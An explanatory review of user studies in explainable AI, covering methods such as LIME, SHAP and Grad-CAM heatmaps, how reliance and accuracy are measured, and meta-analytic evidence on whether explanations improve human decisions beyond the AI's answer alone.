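# When explanations of AI outputs help people: what user studies have found about task difficulty, model design and expertise

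## What is an explanation of an AI output, and how is its quality tested on people?

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of computer science that develops ways to show people why an AI system produced a particular output. It is in demand because most modern systems are hard to follow. A person can read a short list of rules or a small decision tree from beginning to end, but a neural network produces its output through millions of numerical settings that nobody can follow by eye, so researchers call it a black box. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded a large programme on the problem. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (Mangold, Zietz and colleagues, 2025) quotes a definition in which the programme's aim was to let users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems.

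In this literature, an explanation is information that accompanies a model's output and is meant to tell the user why the model gave it. A loan officer might use one to decide whether to accept a risk score, and an engineer might use one to discover that the model is broken. Researchers test whether explanations help with such tasks by running experiments with people. Most of the experiments so far used classifiers, which sort each case into one of a few categories, and most of those classifiers date from before 2025.

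### The main kinds of explanation

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers that tested explanations on people and found that feature attributions were the most common kind. A feature attribution scores each input, such as a number, word or pixel, by how much it affected the output.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a widely used explanation method. LIME makes many altered copies of a single case, for instance by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of a photograph. It runs the model on every copy and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, with the copies closest to the original counting most. The weights in that sum are the explanation. For a model that predicts flu, LIME might list sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence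 against it. The weights describe the model only for cases similar to this patient's, and if the model behaves very irregularly even among those, no simple sum will describe it well.

SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, starts from the model's average prediction and divides up the distance to the prediction for the case at hand. Take an invented model that estimates the risk that a borrower will default. Its average estimate is 0.20, and for one applicant it gives 0.35. SHAP might attribute +0.12 to high debt, +0.06 to a missed payment and −0.03 to long employment:

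0.20 + 0.12 + 0.06 − 0.03 = 0.35

SHAP computes the scores by revealing the applicant's features to the model one at a time and recording how much each changes the expected prediction. The order matters because features interact. Suppose revealing debt first raises the estimate from 0.20 to 0.30, and revealing the missed payment then raises it to 0.38. In the opposite order, the missed payment raises it only to 0.24, and debt adds the remaining 0.14. SHAP averages over all the orders, so debt gets (0.10 + 0.14) / 2 = 0.12 and the missed payment gets (0.08 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.06. In this example, long employment lowers the estimate by 0.03 whenever it is revealed.

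Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of additive scores meets three conditions: the scores sum to the model's output, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature has at least as much effect as before. Exact scores take a long time to compute, so practical versions approximate them, often by assuming that the features are independent. The scores are also easy to misread. A score of +0.12 for debt compares this applicant with the average, and it does not mean that paying off the debt would cut the risk by 0.12.

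For images, the attribution is usually a heatmap, also called a saliency map, which colours the areas that most affected the output. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) describes the method that many user studies use. It works on convolutional networks, image models whose later layers hold a stack of coarse grids, each registering a visual pattern. For a chosen label such as "cat", Grad-CAM calculates how sensitive the label's score is to each grid, adds the grids together weighted by those sensitivities, and sets negative values to zero so that only areas favouring the label remain. In the networks of the time, the map had 14 by 14 cells, which the software stretched over the photograph. Given a picture of a cat and a dog, the "cat" map covers the cat and the "dog" map covers the dog. The map shows little beyond location, and Selvaraju and colleagues concede that it does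 not make clear why the network chose "tiger cat" over some other kind.

A counterfactual explanation shows a small change to the input that would have changed the output. In the standard example, from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), a bank refused a loan to an applicant who earned £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000. Such an explanation doesn't need to describe the model's inner workings. It also leaves much out, since a different change might have had the same effect, and the paper recommends offering several counterfactuals when one is not enough.

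An example-based explanation shows cases that the model treats as similar to the present one. A prototype model classifies a new case by measuring how close it is to typical cases learned in training. Concept-based explanations replace pixels with units that people have words for, such as objects or shapes.

### What participants are asked to do

In forward simulation, participants predict what a model will output, and researchers use their accuracy to measure how well they understand the model. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested 32 undergraduates, all with some background in computer science or statistics, on two neural classifiers. One classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Participants studied 16 cases with the model's outputs, then predicted its output on new cases. They then studied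 the same 16 cases with explanations added and repeated the predictions. In a related test, counterfactual simulation, participants predicted the model's output after an edit to a case whose explanation they had seen. Across both tests, explanations from a method called LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11.25 percentage points, plus or minus about 9. On the film reviews, the increase was 0.99 points, which was not statistically significant.

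A second task has participants make their own decision with the model's help. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, showed people 24 photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI, correct 75% of the time, offered an answer along with either four similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. In a separate experiment with the same photographs, participants only had to predict what the AI would decide. Those who predicted the AI's answer preferred the similar meals, while those who made the decision preferred the ingredient list, even though they caught more of the AI's errors with the similar meals. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer but can ignore it when making their own decision. Success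 at forward simulation is therefore weak evidence that an explanation will improve decisions.

Participants can also look for faults in the model. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad image classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to call any animal on snow a wolf. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten students trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing LIME explanations for the same ten images, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The shift is large, but it may partly come from seeing the images and answering the questions twice, because the experiment had no group that looked at the images again without explanations.

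### Comparison groups and levels of evaluation

That gap matters because the apparent benefit of an explanation depends on what researchers compare it with. The students in Hase and Bansal's experiment predicted the income model's output correctly 70.74% of the time before they saw any explanation, compared with 50% for guessing between two answers. If researchers had measured the benefit against chance, they would have credited the explanations with some 20 points that the students had gained just by watching the model's outputs.

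Participants can also do well on simulation tests without understanding the model. If a model is right nine times out of ten, a participant can predict its outputs well by simply answering the questions themselves, so Hase and Bansal balanced the cases between those the model got right and those it got wrong. They also kept the explained cases separate from the test cases, because a LIME display includes the predicted output and would reveal the answer. Three earlier studies had used the same cases for both.

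The main comparison groups in decision experiments are people with no AI and people in an AI-only condition, who see the model's output without an explanation. Suppose people score 65% unaided, 75% with the AI's answer, and 75% with the answer and an explanation. People given the explanation score ten points higher than the unaided group, but all of that gain comes from the AI's answer. Only a comparison with the AI-only condition isolates the explanation's effect. Buçinca and colleagues included both comparison groups.

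Experiments also differ in how close they come to real use. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, set out three levels that the field still uses:

- **Application-grounded evaluation** puts the explanation before the people who would use it, on the real task or a close version of it: doctors making diagnoses, for example. Explanations written by other people serve as an important baseline.
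- **Human-grounded evaluation** gives lay participants a simplified task, such as forward simulation or choosing the better of two explanations. It costs less and allows larger samples.
- **Functionally-grounded evaluation** involves no participants. A formal property, such as the number of features in the explanation, stands in for quality.

Doshi-Velez and Kim considered formal properties most appropriate as measures of quality once experiments with people had validated the type of model. For example, a low feature count is a reasonable target only if experiments have shown that people do better with fewer features.

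### Reliance and accuracy

Once people decide with an AI's help, they can go wrong in two ways. Overreliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance is following it when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. For a question with two possible answers, these behaviours fix the accuracy of the final decisions. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, express it as the share of correct advice that people follow plus the share of wrong advice that they override, both counted out of all decisions. Let *p* be how often the AI is right, *f* how often users follow it when it is right, and *w* how often they follow it when it is wrong. Then:

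accuracy = *p* × *f* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *w*)

With *p* = 0.8, *f* = 0.9 and *w* = 0.6, this gives 0.72 + 0.08 = 0.80, the same accuracy as the AI alone. Users rejected wrong answers in 8% of all cases and right answers in another 8%, so their involvement did not change overall accuracy. Schoeffer and colleagues use the term complementarity when the final decisions are better than the AI's alone, which here requires users to correct more errors than they introduce. The formula does not directly apply to questions with more than two answers, because someone who rejects wrong advice may still choose another wrong answer.

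The same arithmetic shows why accuracy alone is a poor measure of an explanation's effect. The table compares two hypothetical explanations with the previous case.

| | *f* | *w* | Accuracy if the AI is right 80% of the time | Accuracy if the AI is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Explanation that makes users follow the AI more often | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
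| Explanation that helps users catch errors | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.74 |

With the better AI, the two explanations look equally good. If the AI gets worse and users behave as before, the persuasive explanation does slightly more harm than good, while the other keeps its advantage. Researchers have to report *f* and *w* separately to tell the two explanations apart.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested natural-language explanations of AI advice that drew on several types of input. The explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the advice was a single combined verdict, and by 3.8 points when it was broken down by input type. But when the AI was wrong, participants overrode it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The study therefore warns against interpreting the gain as a better ability to tell good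 advice from bad.

It is also hard to tell whether a user has followed the AI, because a user who agrees with it may have reached the same answer unaided. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore defines reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation when the human's own recommendation differs from it. To measure this directly, researchers must ask people to answer once before they see the advice and once after. This design is now usual, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found it in 20 of 22 studies. It lets researchers count how often users abandon a wrong first answer for correct advice, and how often they keep a correct one despite wrong advice. But Schoeffer and colleagues point out that the design is unrealistic for many workplaces, which have no such first step, and that people may cling to an answer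 they have already given.

### What "quality" can mean, and how often anyone tests it

A good explanation might be one that people understand, that makes them trust the system, that is faithful to the model, or that is useful for a decision. An explanation can have some of these properties without the others, so each needs its own test.

Faithfulness, also called correctness, is how closely the explanation matches what actually drove the output, and researchers can often check it without participants. Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple classifiers that used at most ten features for any case, so they knew which features mattered, and LIME recovered more than 90% of them. Testing understanding requires something like forward simulation, in which people predict the model's output, because people's sense of having understood a model often doesn't match their ability to predict it. Trust is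 an attitude, which researchers usually measure with rating scales, while reliance is behaviour, and someone short of time may rely on a system without trusting it. More trust is not always the goal, and the explanations of the wolf classifier were useful because they lowered it. To test whether an explanation helps with a decision, researchers have to measure the decisions people make. About 20 of the 97 papers that Rong and colleagues reviewed measured how well people performed together with an AI.

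Researchers now also use language models as a cheaper substitute for human participants. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used forward simulation to test language models' own verbal explanations, with both human users and language models as judges. Other recent work uses only language models. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) cautions that a language model in the participant's role can do the task without using the explanation, in which case its score is weak evidence of what a person would learn from reading it.

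Tests on people remain rare. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on XAI. Of these, 253 had terms in the title or abstract that suggested an evaluation with people, and 128 (0.7% of the total) had actually done one. The true share is probably higher, since the search would miss papers that mention a user study only in the body of the text. Suh and colleagues cite a hand review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences that found user evaluations in one in five, and Rong and colleagues also give a figure of about 20%.

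Many of the tests are weak. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part. Many asked participants little more than whether they found the output explainable, or had them choose between the new explanation and an obviously defective one. Studies of appropriate reliance use stricter measures, but of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis examined, 20 recruited novices and seven used a simulated AI instead of a working model.

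## Do explanations improve decisions more than the AI's answer alone?

On average, adding an explanation to an AI's answer improves people's decisions only slightly. Haag's (2026) meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, took a weighted average of results from 33 studies. People who saw the AI's answer with an explanation did clearly better than people who worked without AI, but only a little better than people who saw only the answer. In the most soundly run experiments, the benefit of the explanation was too small to distinguish from zero.

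### The pooled results

Haag searched three databases, followed citations to and from the relevant articles, and included 27 articles reporting the 33 studies. Each study had to test how feature attributions, counterfactual explanations or example-based explanations affected decisions that could be scored as right or wrong. It also had to have a comparison group with no AI or with the AI's answer alone, and use different people in each condition. Participants had to see the explanation while deciding. Haag left out forward simulation.

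For each comparison, Haag calculated the standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two group averages divided by the spread of individual scores. This puts easy and hard tasks on the same scale. The pooled difference was 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76) between AI with explanations and no AI, and 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) between AI with explanations and the AI's answer alone.

Suppose individual scores on a task have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, which is within the range found in such experiments. A difference of 0.52 is then about six points of accuracy, and a difference of 0.09 is about one point (0.09 × 12 = 1.1). In 100 decisions, people who saw the AI's answer with an explanation would get about one more right than people who saw the answer alone.

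Even that estimate may be too high. Haag rated each study with a standard checklist for randomised trials, which covers, for example, how researchers assigned people to groups and whether they dropped participants afterwards. Seventeen studies had a low risk of bias, twelve raised some concerns and four had a high risk. The average benefit of explanations over the AI's answer alone was 0.28 in the high-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in the low-risk ones. The last figure is about half a point of accuracy on the same illustrative scale, and it is not statistically significant. Its interval runs from −0.04 to 0.14, so the low-risk studies are consistent with a small average benefit but not a large one.

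The type of explanation made no significant difference. Compared with the AI-only condition, feature attributions had an average benefit of 0.11, example-based explanations 0.07 and counterfactual explanations −0.02. The estimate for counterfactuals is imprecise, with an interval from −0.26 to 0.21, so the result does not show that all three types work equally well. Still, designers have no good grounds in these data for choosing one type over another.

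*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence...* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) had found similar figures in nine articles, with explained AI showing a benefit of 0.59 over no AI and 0.07 over the AI-only condition. The 0.07 benefit was not significant (interval −0.15 to 0.30), but it rested on only 999 participants, compared with 7,706 in Haag's analysis. The two analyses share some experiments, so they are not independent. Schemmer and colleagues counted the AI's confidence score as an explanation, while Haag counted it as part of the AI-only condition, so the small benefit over that condition does not seem to depend on how the score is classified.

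Schemmer and colleagues also estimated that the true effect in a new experiment would probably fall between −0.59 and 0.74. If one standard deviation is 12 percentage points of accuracy, that range runs from a loss of about seven points to a gain of about nine. The average effect, which is close to zero, is therefore a poor guide to what a particular explanation will do on a particular task.

Both analyses consist of classification experiments, and the studies in Haag's date from 2024 or earlier. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a meta-analysis that includes only experiments with generative AI, covers newer systems. AI agents carry it out, from searching for papers to extracting the numbers. Its October 2026 run drew on 420 papers. People working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.53, and the gain was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation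 (p = 0.002).

That last result is weaker evidence for explanations than it looks, because it concerns the gain over people working alone, not over an AI-only condition. The experiments with explanations may also have differed from the others in their tasks or participants. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such factors without correcting for multiple comparisons, and they treat the findings as exploratory. Their earlier 2024 meta-analysis, mostly about older kinds of AI, found no significant improvement from explanations, as Guo, Ustun and Hullman note in *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025).

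### Which experiments the averages leave out

Haag's selection rules make the studies comparable but narrow what the average covers. Haag excluded 37 otherwise relevant reports because they had no suitable right-or-wrong measure. The rules leave out tasks such as estimating the price of a house, ranking job candidates, and most writing or planning with a chatbot. Haag also measured only accuracy, so the average doesn't measure whether explanations saved time or taught people something for later.

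Haag excluded another 47 reports under a rule against within-subject experiments, in which each participant works under several conditions, for example first without explanations and then with them. Haag's reason was that people learn as they go, which can make the later condition look better. But this design needs fewer participants, so it appeals to researchers who study doctors or other people who are hard to recruit. The rule may therefore have removed a disproportionate share of the evidence on experts.

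Experts are scarce in the remaining evidence. Haag describes only one medical sample, in a pair of neurology experiments whose other sample came from the general public. The pooled figures mostly cover lay people doing short tasks, so they cannot settle whether explanations help clinicians. Haag also could not test whether the benefit depends on the AI's accuracy, the faithfulness of the explanation or the user's knowledge of AI, because most studies did not report these or varied them too little.

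### Why the average gain is small

An average near zero could mean that most explanations do little, or that large gains in some experiments cancel large losses in others. Haag estimated that half of the variation among the 68 comparisons with an AI-only condition was more than chance would produce. Without the five most extreme comparisons, that share fell to 15%, while the average barely changed, at 0.10. Removing extreme results always makes the rest look more alike, but a drop this large suggests that most experiments found little or no difference.

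Explanations often add little, in part because the AI's answer alone already provides most of the improvement. An explanation can improve a decision only if the person would otherwise have rejected good advice or followed bad advice. Explanations can also improve some decisions and worsen others within the same experiment, leaving the overall score unchanged.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found this second pattern. In the earlier studies they reviewed, the AI alone did better than people working with it. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI 87.0%, and people with the AI's help 74.6%. Participants in such a study would do best by accepting every AI answer, so it is a poor test of whether explanations help people spot errors.

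Bansal and colleagues therefore selected examples on which the AI was about as accurate as the average person. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. People who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. The explanations highlighted influential words in the reviews and gave short justifications written by experts for the logic questions. Some explanations covered only the AI's answer, and others also covered its second choice. An adaptive version added the second choice only when the AI was unsure.

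The table gives the average accuracy in each group, in per cent, as Schemmer and colleagues list it.

| What participants saw | Beer reviews | Book reviews | Logic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 82.0 | 87.5 | 58.0 |
| AI's answer and confidence | 89.0 | 90.5 | 69.5 |
| The same, plus an explanation of the answer | 88.0 | 92.0 | 68.5 |
| The same, plus explanations of the top two answers | 87.5 | 91.0 | 68.0 |
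| The same, plus adaptive explanations from the AI | 88.0 | 92.0 | not tested |
| The same, plus adaptive explanations from experts | 89.5 | 91.0 | 70.0 |

Showing people the AI's answer and confidence raised their scores by 3 to 11.5 points. Adding an explanation changed scores by at most 1.5 points in either direction, and no explanation produced a significant improvement. Even explanations written by experts made little difference, so the weakness of automatic methods cannot fully account for this.

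Although the averages were flat, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. They often raised accuracy when the AI was correct and lowered it when the AI erred. The same happened in a pilot study, in which 150 crowd workers judged beer reviews with help from logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weights assigned to words. The effect was weaker there when the display also highlighted words that counted against the AI's answer. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the extra highlights led people to consider the alternative. If a review opened with praise and ended with a complaint, for example, someone who saw only the praise highlighted could stop reading before the complaint.

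*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) compared explanations with the AI's answer alone. This is a less demanding test than comparing them with an answer plus a confidence score, which already gives people a hint about when to doubt the AI. The study gave 300 crowd workers 50 cases each. Half of the workers predicted whether a person's income was above a threshold, helped by a neural network that was right about 84% of the time. The other half predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, helped by a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, that was right about 69% of the time. The explanations were short rules, called anchors, that listed features sufficient to fix the AI's prediction whatever the other features were.

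On the income task, people scored about 64% without AI, 70% with the AI's answer and 73% with the answer and an explanation. The three-point gain from adding the explanation could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28). On the reoffending task, the scores were about 64%, 64% and 60%, and Alufaisan and colleagues found no significant differences between the groups. But in Schemmer and colleagues' analysis, the interval for the four-point drop excludes zero, and the drop was the most harmful result in their comparison with the AI's answer alone. The safest reading is that the explanations did not help on this task and may have made decisions worse.

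Participants in both tasks followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they had some sense of when to doubt it. Explanations did not help them get better at this. Of the 100 people who saw explanations, four were more accurate than the AI they worked with, compared with ten of the 100 who saw only its answers. Alufaisan and colleagues point out that without the group that saw only answers, they might have credited explanations with the whole nine-point improvement on the income task.

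### How persuasion alone can raise accuracy

Even a real gain over the AI-only condition does not prove that an explanation has improved people's judgement. The accuracy formula for two-option questions shows why. In the earlier example, the AI was right 80% of the time (*p*), people followed 90% of its correct answers (*f*) and 60% of its wrong ones (*w*), and their decisions were right 80% of the time. Now suppose that an explanation contains nothing useful but makes the AI more convincing, so that both following rates rise by five percentage points. People then follow 95% of the correct answers and reject 35% of the wrong ones:

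0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.76 + 0.07 = 0.83

Accuracy rises by three percentage points because, in every 100 decisions, people accept four more correct answers and one more wrong answer. They are no better at telling the two apart, since they follow correct answers 30 percentage points more often than wrong ones both before and after the explanation is added. The explanation only makes them more likely to accept the AI's answers, yet their accuracy now exceeds the AI's own 80%.

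If explanations increase the rates at which people follow the AI when it is right and when it is wrong by the same amount *d*, accuracy changes by (2*p* − 1) × *d*, where *p* is the AI's accuracy. This kind of persuasion helps more when the AI is more accurate, has no effect on accuracy when the AI is right half the time, and does harm when the AI is right less often than that. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, an increase of less than two points in both rates would produce a gain of 1.1 points, the size of Haag's pooled estimate on the illustrative scale. Persuasion could therefore account for all of the average benefit, but we can't tell whether it does without both rates from each study.

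Explanations can increase reliance and still leave accuracy unchanged, as they did in Bansal and colleagues' experiments. In the formula, with *p* = 0.8, the gain and the loss cancel if *w* rises four times as much as *f*. That can happen on an easy task, where people already accept nearly all of the correct answers and explanations mainly lead them to accept more of the wrong ones.

### How much an explanation could add at best

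A small gain is a disappointing result if there was a lot to gain, and an unsurprising one if there was not. Guo and colleagues developed a way to estimate the difference. They start from an imaginary ideal decision-maker who knows how every pattern in the data relates to the correct answer and always makes the best choice. They then compare three levels of performance:

- the best score possible for someone who knows only how common each answer is;
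- the best score possible for someone who knows only what people decided without the explanation;
- the best score possible for someone who makes full use of the case itself, such as the text of a review.

The gap between the first and third levels is the most anyone could gain by studying the cases. The gap between the second and third is the most an explanation could add. Suppose that half of a set of reviews are fake, that people judge them correctly 60% of the time, and that the best use of the text would make them right 90% of the time. Studying the reviews could then improve accuracy by at most 40 percentage points over guessing, and an explanation could add at most 30 points to what people already achieve. This limit assumes that people have no relevant information beyond the case in front of them.

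Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal decision-maker would gain nothing from any explanation that a program computes from the case and the model's output, because the explanation contains no information beyond those two. For example, a heatmap over a review can only help people find or use clues that are already in the review. Such explanations can therefore improve decisions only if people would otherwise leave useful information unused.

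Guo and colleagues applied the method to two existing sets of experiments, one on detecting fake hotel reviews and the other Bansal and colleagues' work on beer and book reviews. In the fake-review task, people's decisions without explanations captured only about a fifth of the information the text could have given them, so they had much room to improve. Heatmaps over the words raised accuracy by 10 points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8.

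For the beer and book reviews, by contrast, the measured effects of the explanations ranged from a loss of two points to a gain of one. Most people can tell whether a reviewer liked a beer, and the highlighted words mostly pointed to things they had already considered. In the book reviews, highlights for the AI's answer carried about half of the useful information in the text, but people already had nearly all of that information. Guo and colleagues argue that their method would have predicted this failure to help before the experiment began.

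Heatmaps that highlighted words at random also raised accuracy on fake reviews, by 7 percentage points, even though random highlights contain no clues about whether a review is fake. They may have made people read more carefully or made the AI look more credible. In the study of fake reviews that Bansal and colleagues cite, the AI was right 87% of the time. At that level of accuracy, getting people to follow the AI about 9.5 percentage points more often would raise their accuracy by 7 points. The real heatmaps did only 3 points better than the random ones, and the confidence intervals of the two estimates overlap.

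The method estimates how much decisions could improve, but it cannot guarantee that an explanation will produce that improvement. The estimates also depend on how the researchers group similar texts, because every review is unique and an ideal decision-maker who could memorise them all would appear to be perfect. Guo and colleagues recommend that researchers first test a small sample of people without explanations, see what they miss, and then choose explanations that supply it.

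## For which tasks do heatmaps on images help?

Heatmaps help most when a person needs to know which part of an image matters and can work out the rest by looking there. They can help people notice that a classifier relies on a photograph's background, learn to tell similar things apart, or find a possible defect during an inspection. They have mostly not helped people name what a picture shows or understand why a model confuses two things that look alike.

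*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) is the widest survey of this evidence. It reviewed 68 user studies published from 2016 to early 2024, all of which used heatmaps computed from real neural networks and measured how well people performed. Unlike Haag's meta-analysis, it included forward simulation and within-subject experiments.

Forty-seven of the studies compared heatmaps with no explanation. Müller found a benefit in 55.3% of these, a negative effect in 29.8% and no effect in 70.2%. The figures add up to about 155% because one study can fall into all three groups. For example, if heatmaps raised accuracy on clear photographs, did not change accuracy on blurred ones and slowed people down on both, the study would count once in each group.

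The review therefore doesn't show that heatmaps work 55% of the time. The percentages also don't reflect the size of each effect, and a benefit in one condition counts as much as a benefit in all of them. Müller set no minimum standard of quality, and only 52.9% of the 68 studies reported statistical tests of people's performance. The review is more useful for comparing tasks in which people judge the model, for instance by predicting its output or looking for faults, with tasks in which they judge the image itself.

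### Finding a model's bias, its strategy and the cause of its errors

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) used the same procedure for three tasks. Each of the 1,150 crowd workers studied five images with the labels a neural image classifier had given them, predicted its labels for seven new images, and then did the same twice more with fresh images. Most groups saw heatmaps while studying, but nobody saw them during the tests.

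One comparison group saw no explanations, and another saw decoy heatmaps, which marked visually striking areas whether or not the model used them. The decoys show whether a coloured overlay helps just by making people look harder.

The first task repeated the wolf and husky example, with a model that had learned to classify the animals by background. In the second, the model distinguished the leaves of two plant families that people cannot tell apart by shape, so participants had to work out which details it used. The third used photographs of red foxes and kit foxes, which the model often confuses, and it had misclassified half of the photographs. The table gives the percentage of outputs that people predicted correctly, averaged over the three tests, for two of the six heatmap methods. One of these, SmoothGrad, averages the heatmaps of many slightly noisy copies of an image.

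| What participants saw while studying | Husky or wolf | Two kinds of leaf | Two kinds of fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Decoy heatmap | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |

Three of the six methods significantly improved predictions on the wolves and huskies, and three did on the leaves, but only SmoothGrad helped with both. No method helped with the foxes. The wolf result is stronger evidence than Ribeiro and colleagues' because separate groups studied with and without heatmaps. Grad-CAM still raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points.

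Colin and colleagues attribute the pattern to the fact that a heatmap shows where in the image the model found its evidence, but not what it found there. For a wolf on snow, the location is enough, because if the heatmap highlights the snow and not the animal, the model is using the background. With the leaves, people can look at the highlighted edge or vein and see how the two families differ. But if a heatmap highlights a fox's ears, the model might be responding to how pointed they are or how broad they are at the base. Both species have ears, and the heatmap does not show which property separates them.

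To check this, Colin and colleagues compared the highlighted areas of the two classes in each task, using software that approximates human judgements of visual similarity. The more alike the areas looked, the less the heatmaps helped, and the areas highlighted on the foxes scored high on similarity with every method. Standard faithfulness scores did not predict which heatmaps would be useful.

The evidence for this explanation is a correlation across three tasks that also differ in other ways. For example, the biased wolf model's mistakes follow a simple rule, while the fox errors may follow no rule that a person could learn from 15 examples. However, the fox result matches Müller's review, in which none of the studies that asked people to work out why a model misclassifies images found that heatmaps helped.

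### From noticing a bias to rejecting the model

In Müller's view, the evidence that heatmaps help is most consistent for detecting bias. AI developers also said in interviews that they used heatmaps to spot models that relied on unreasonable parts of an image. But some developers stopped looking once they had found one apparent fault, and people who notice something odd in a heatmap do not always act on it.

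Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sold dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw photographs, the predicted breeds and heatmaps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. The median rating was 3 or 4 for a normal model, depending on the type of heatmap, and 2 or 3 for a model that relied on the background. Most testers noticed that the heatmaps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but some still recommended the model.

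Participants gave lower ratings to a model trained with wrong labels, with medians of 1 or 2. They based these ratings mostly on the predicted breeds, which were visibly wrong, and not on the heatmaps. Adebayo and colleagues describe no group that saw the predictions without heatmaps, so the experiment cannot show how much the heatmaps contributed to any of the ratings.

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger experiment that did include such a group. In it, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, rated dog-breed models on the same scale. Some were warned that a model might rely on an irrelevant cue. In both the warned and unwarned groups, the median rating of the faulty model was 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad heatmaps, but the difference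 was statistically significant only in the unwarned group.

The paper concludes that the heatmaps were ineffective, while Müller counts the study among those that found a benefit. Both readings fit the data. Heatmaps made people more doubtful about a model they were right to doubt, but a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, and few companies would withdraw a product over a neutral rating. The median fell to 2 only when people had received the warning and saw a concept-based explanation, which measured how much the model depended on named features.

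Adebayo and colleagues also tested heatmaps without human participants, and their results suggest why an unexpected bias is hard to find. They trained models to read X-rays of hands and knees and made some of them depend on a hospital tag printed on the image. The heatmaps usually marked the tag when it was in the image, but otherwise gave little sign that anything was wrong with the model. A person who does not already suspect the tag may therefore never check an image that contains it.

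The heatmaps also tended to highlight the tag even when the model did not rely on it, so a highlighted tag does not prove a bias. When the misleading cue was a blurred background, which has no clear outline, even someone who knew what to look for could not reliably detect it from the heatmaps. Heatmaps therefore work better for checking a specific suspicion about a visible cue than for finding unknown faults.

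### Saying what an image shows

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested how well 320 lay people could judge whether a model's answer was right, rather than what the model had relied on. About half saw photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday objects and animals, and the others saw only dogs of 120 breeds. Each photograph came with a label from ResNet-34, a convolutional network, and the network's confidence in that label, and participants had to say whether the label was correct. The network had labelled a third of the photographs correctly and a third incorrectly, and the remaining third contained tiny alterations that the researchers had made to fool it.

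On the everyday photographs, people who saw only the label and its confidence were right 72.4% of the time, compared with 72.6% for those who had a Grad-CAM heatmap, which is no real difference. On the dogs, accuracy was 61.7% without heatmaps and 60.6% with Grad-CAM. Another method, which searches for the small set of pixels that gives the label the highest score, reduced accuracy to 56.7%, a statistically significant drop.

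To further test whether the explanations mattered, Nguyen and colleagues showed some participants heatmaps from a separate program that marks the most noticeable object in a picture without using the classifier. These participants scored 72.1% on the everyday photographs and 61.7% on the dogs, about the same as people with Grad-CAM. In most photographs the main object is easy to see, so a heatmap that covers it adds little, whichever program produced it.

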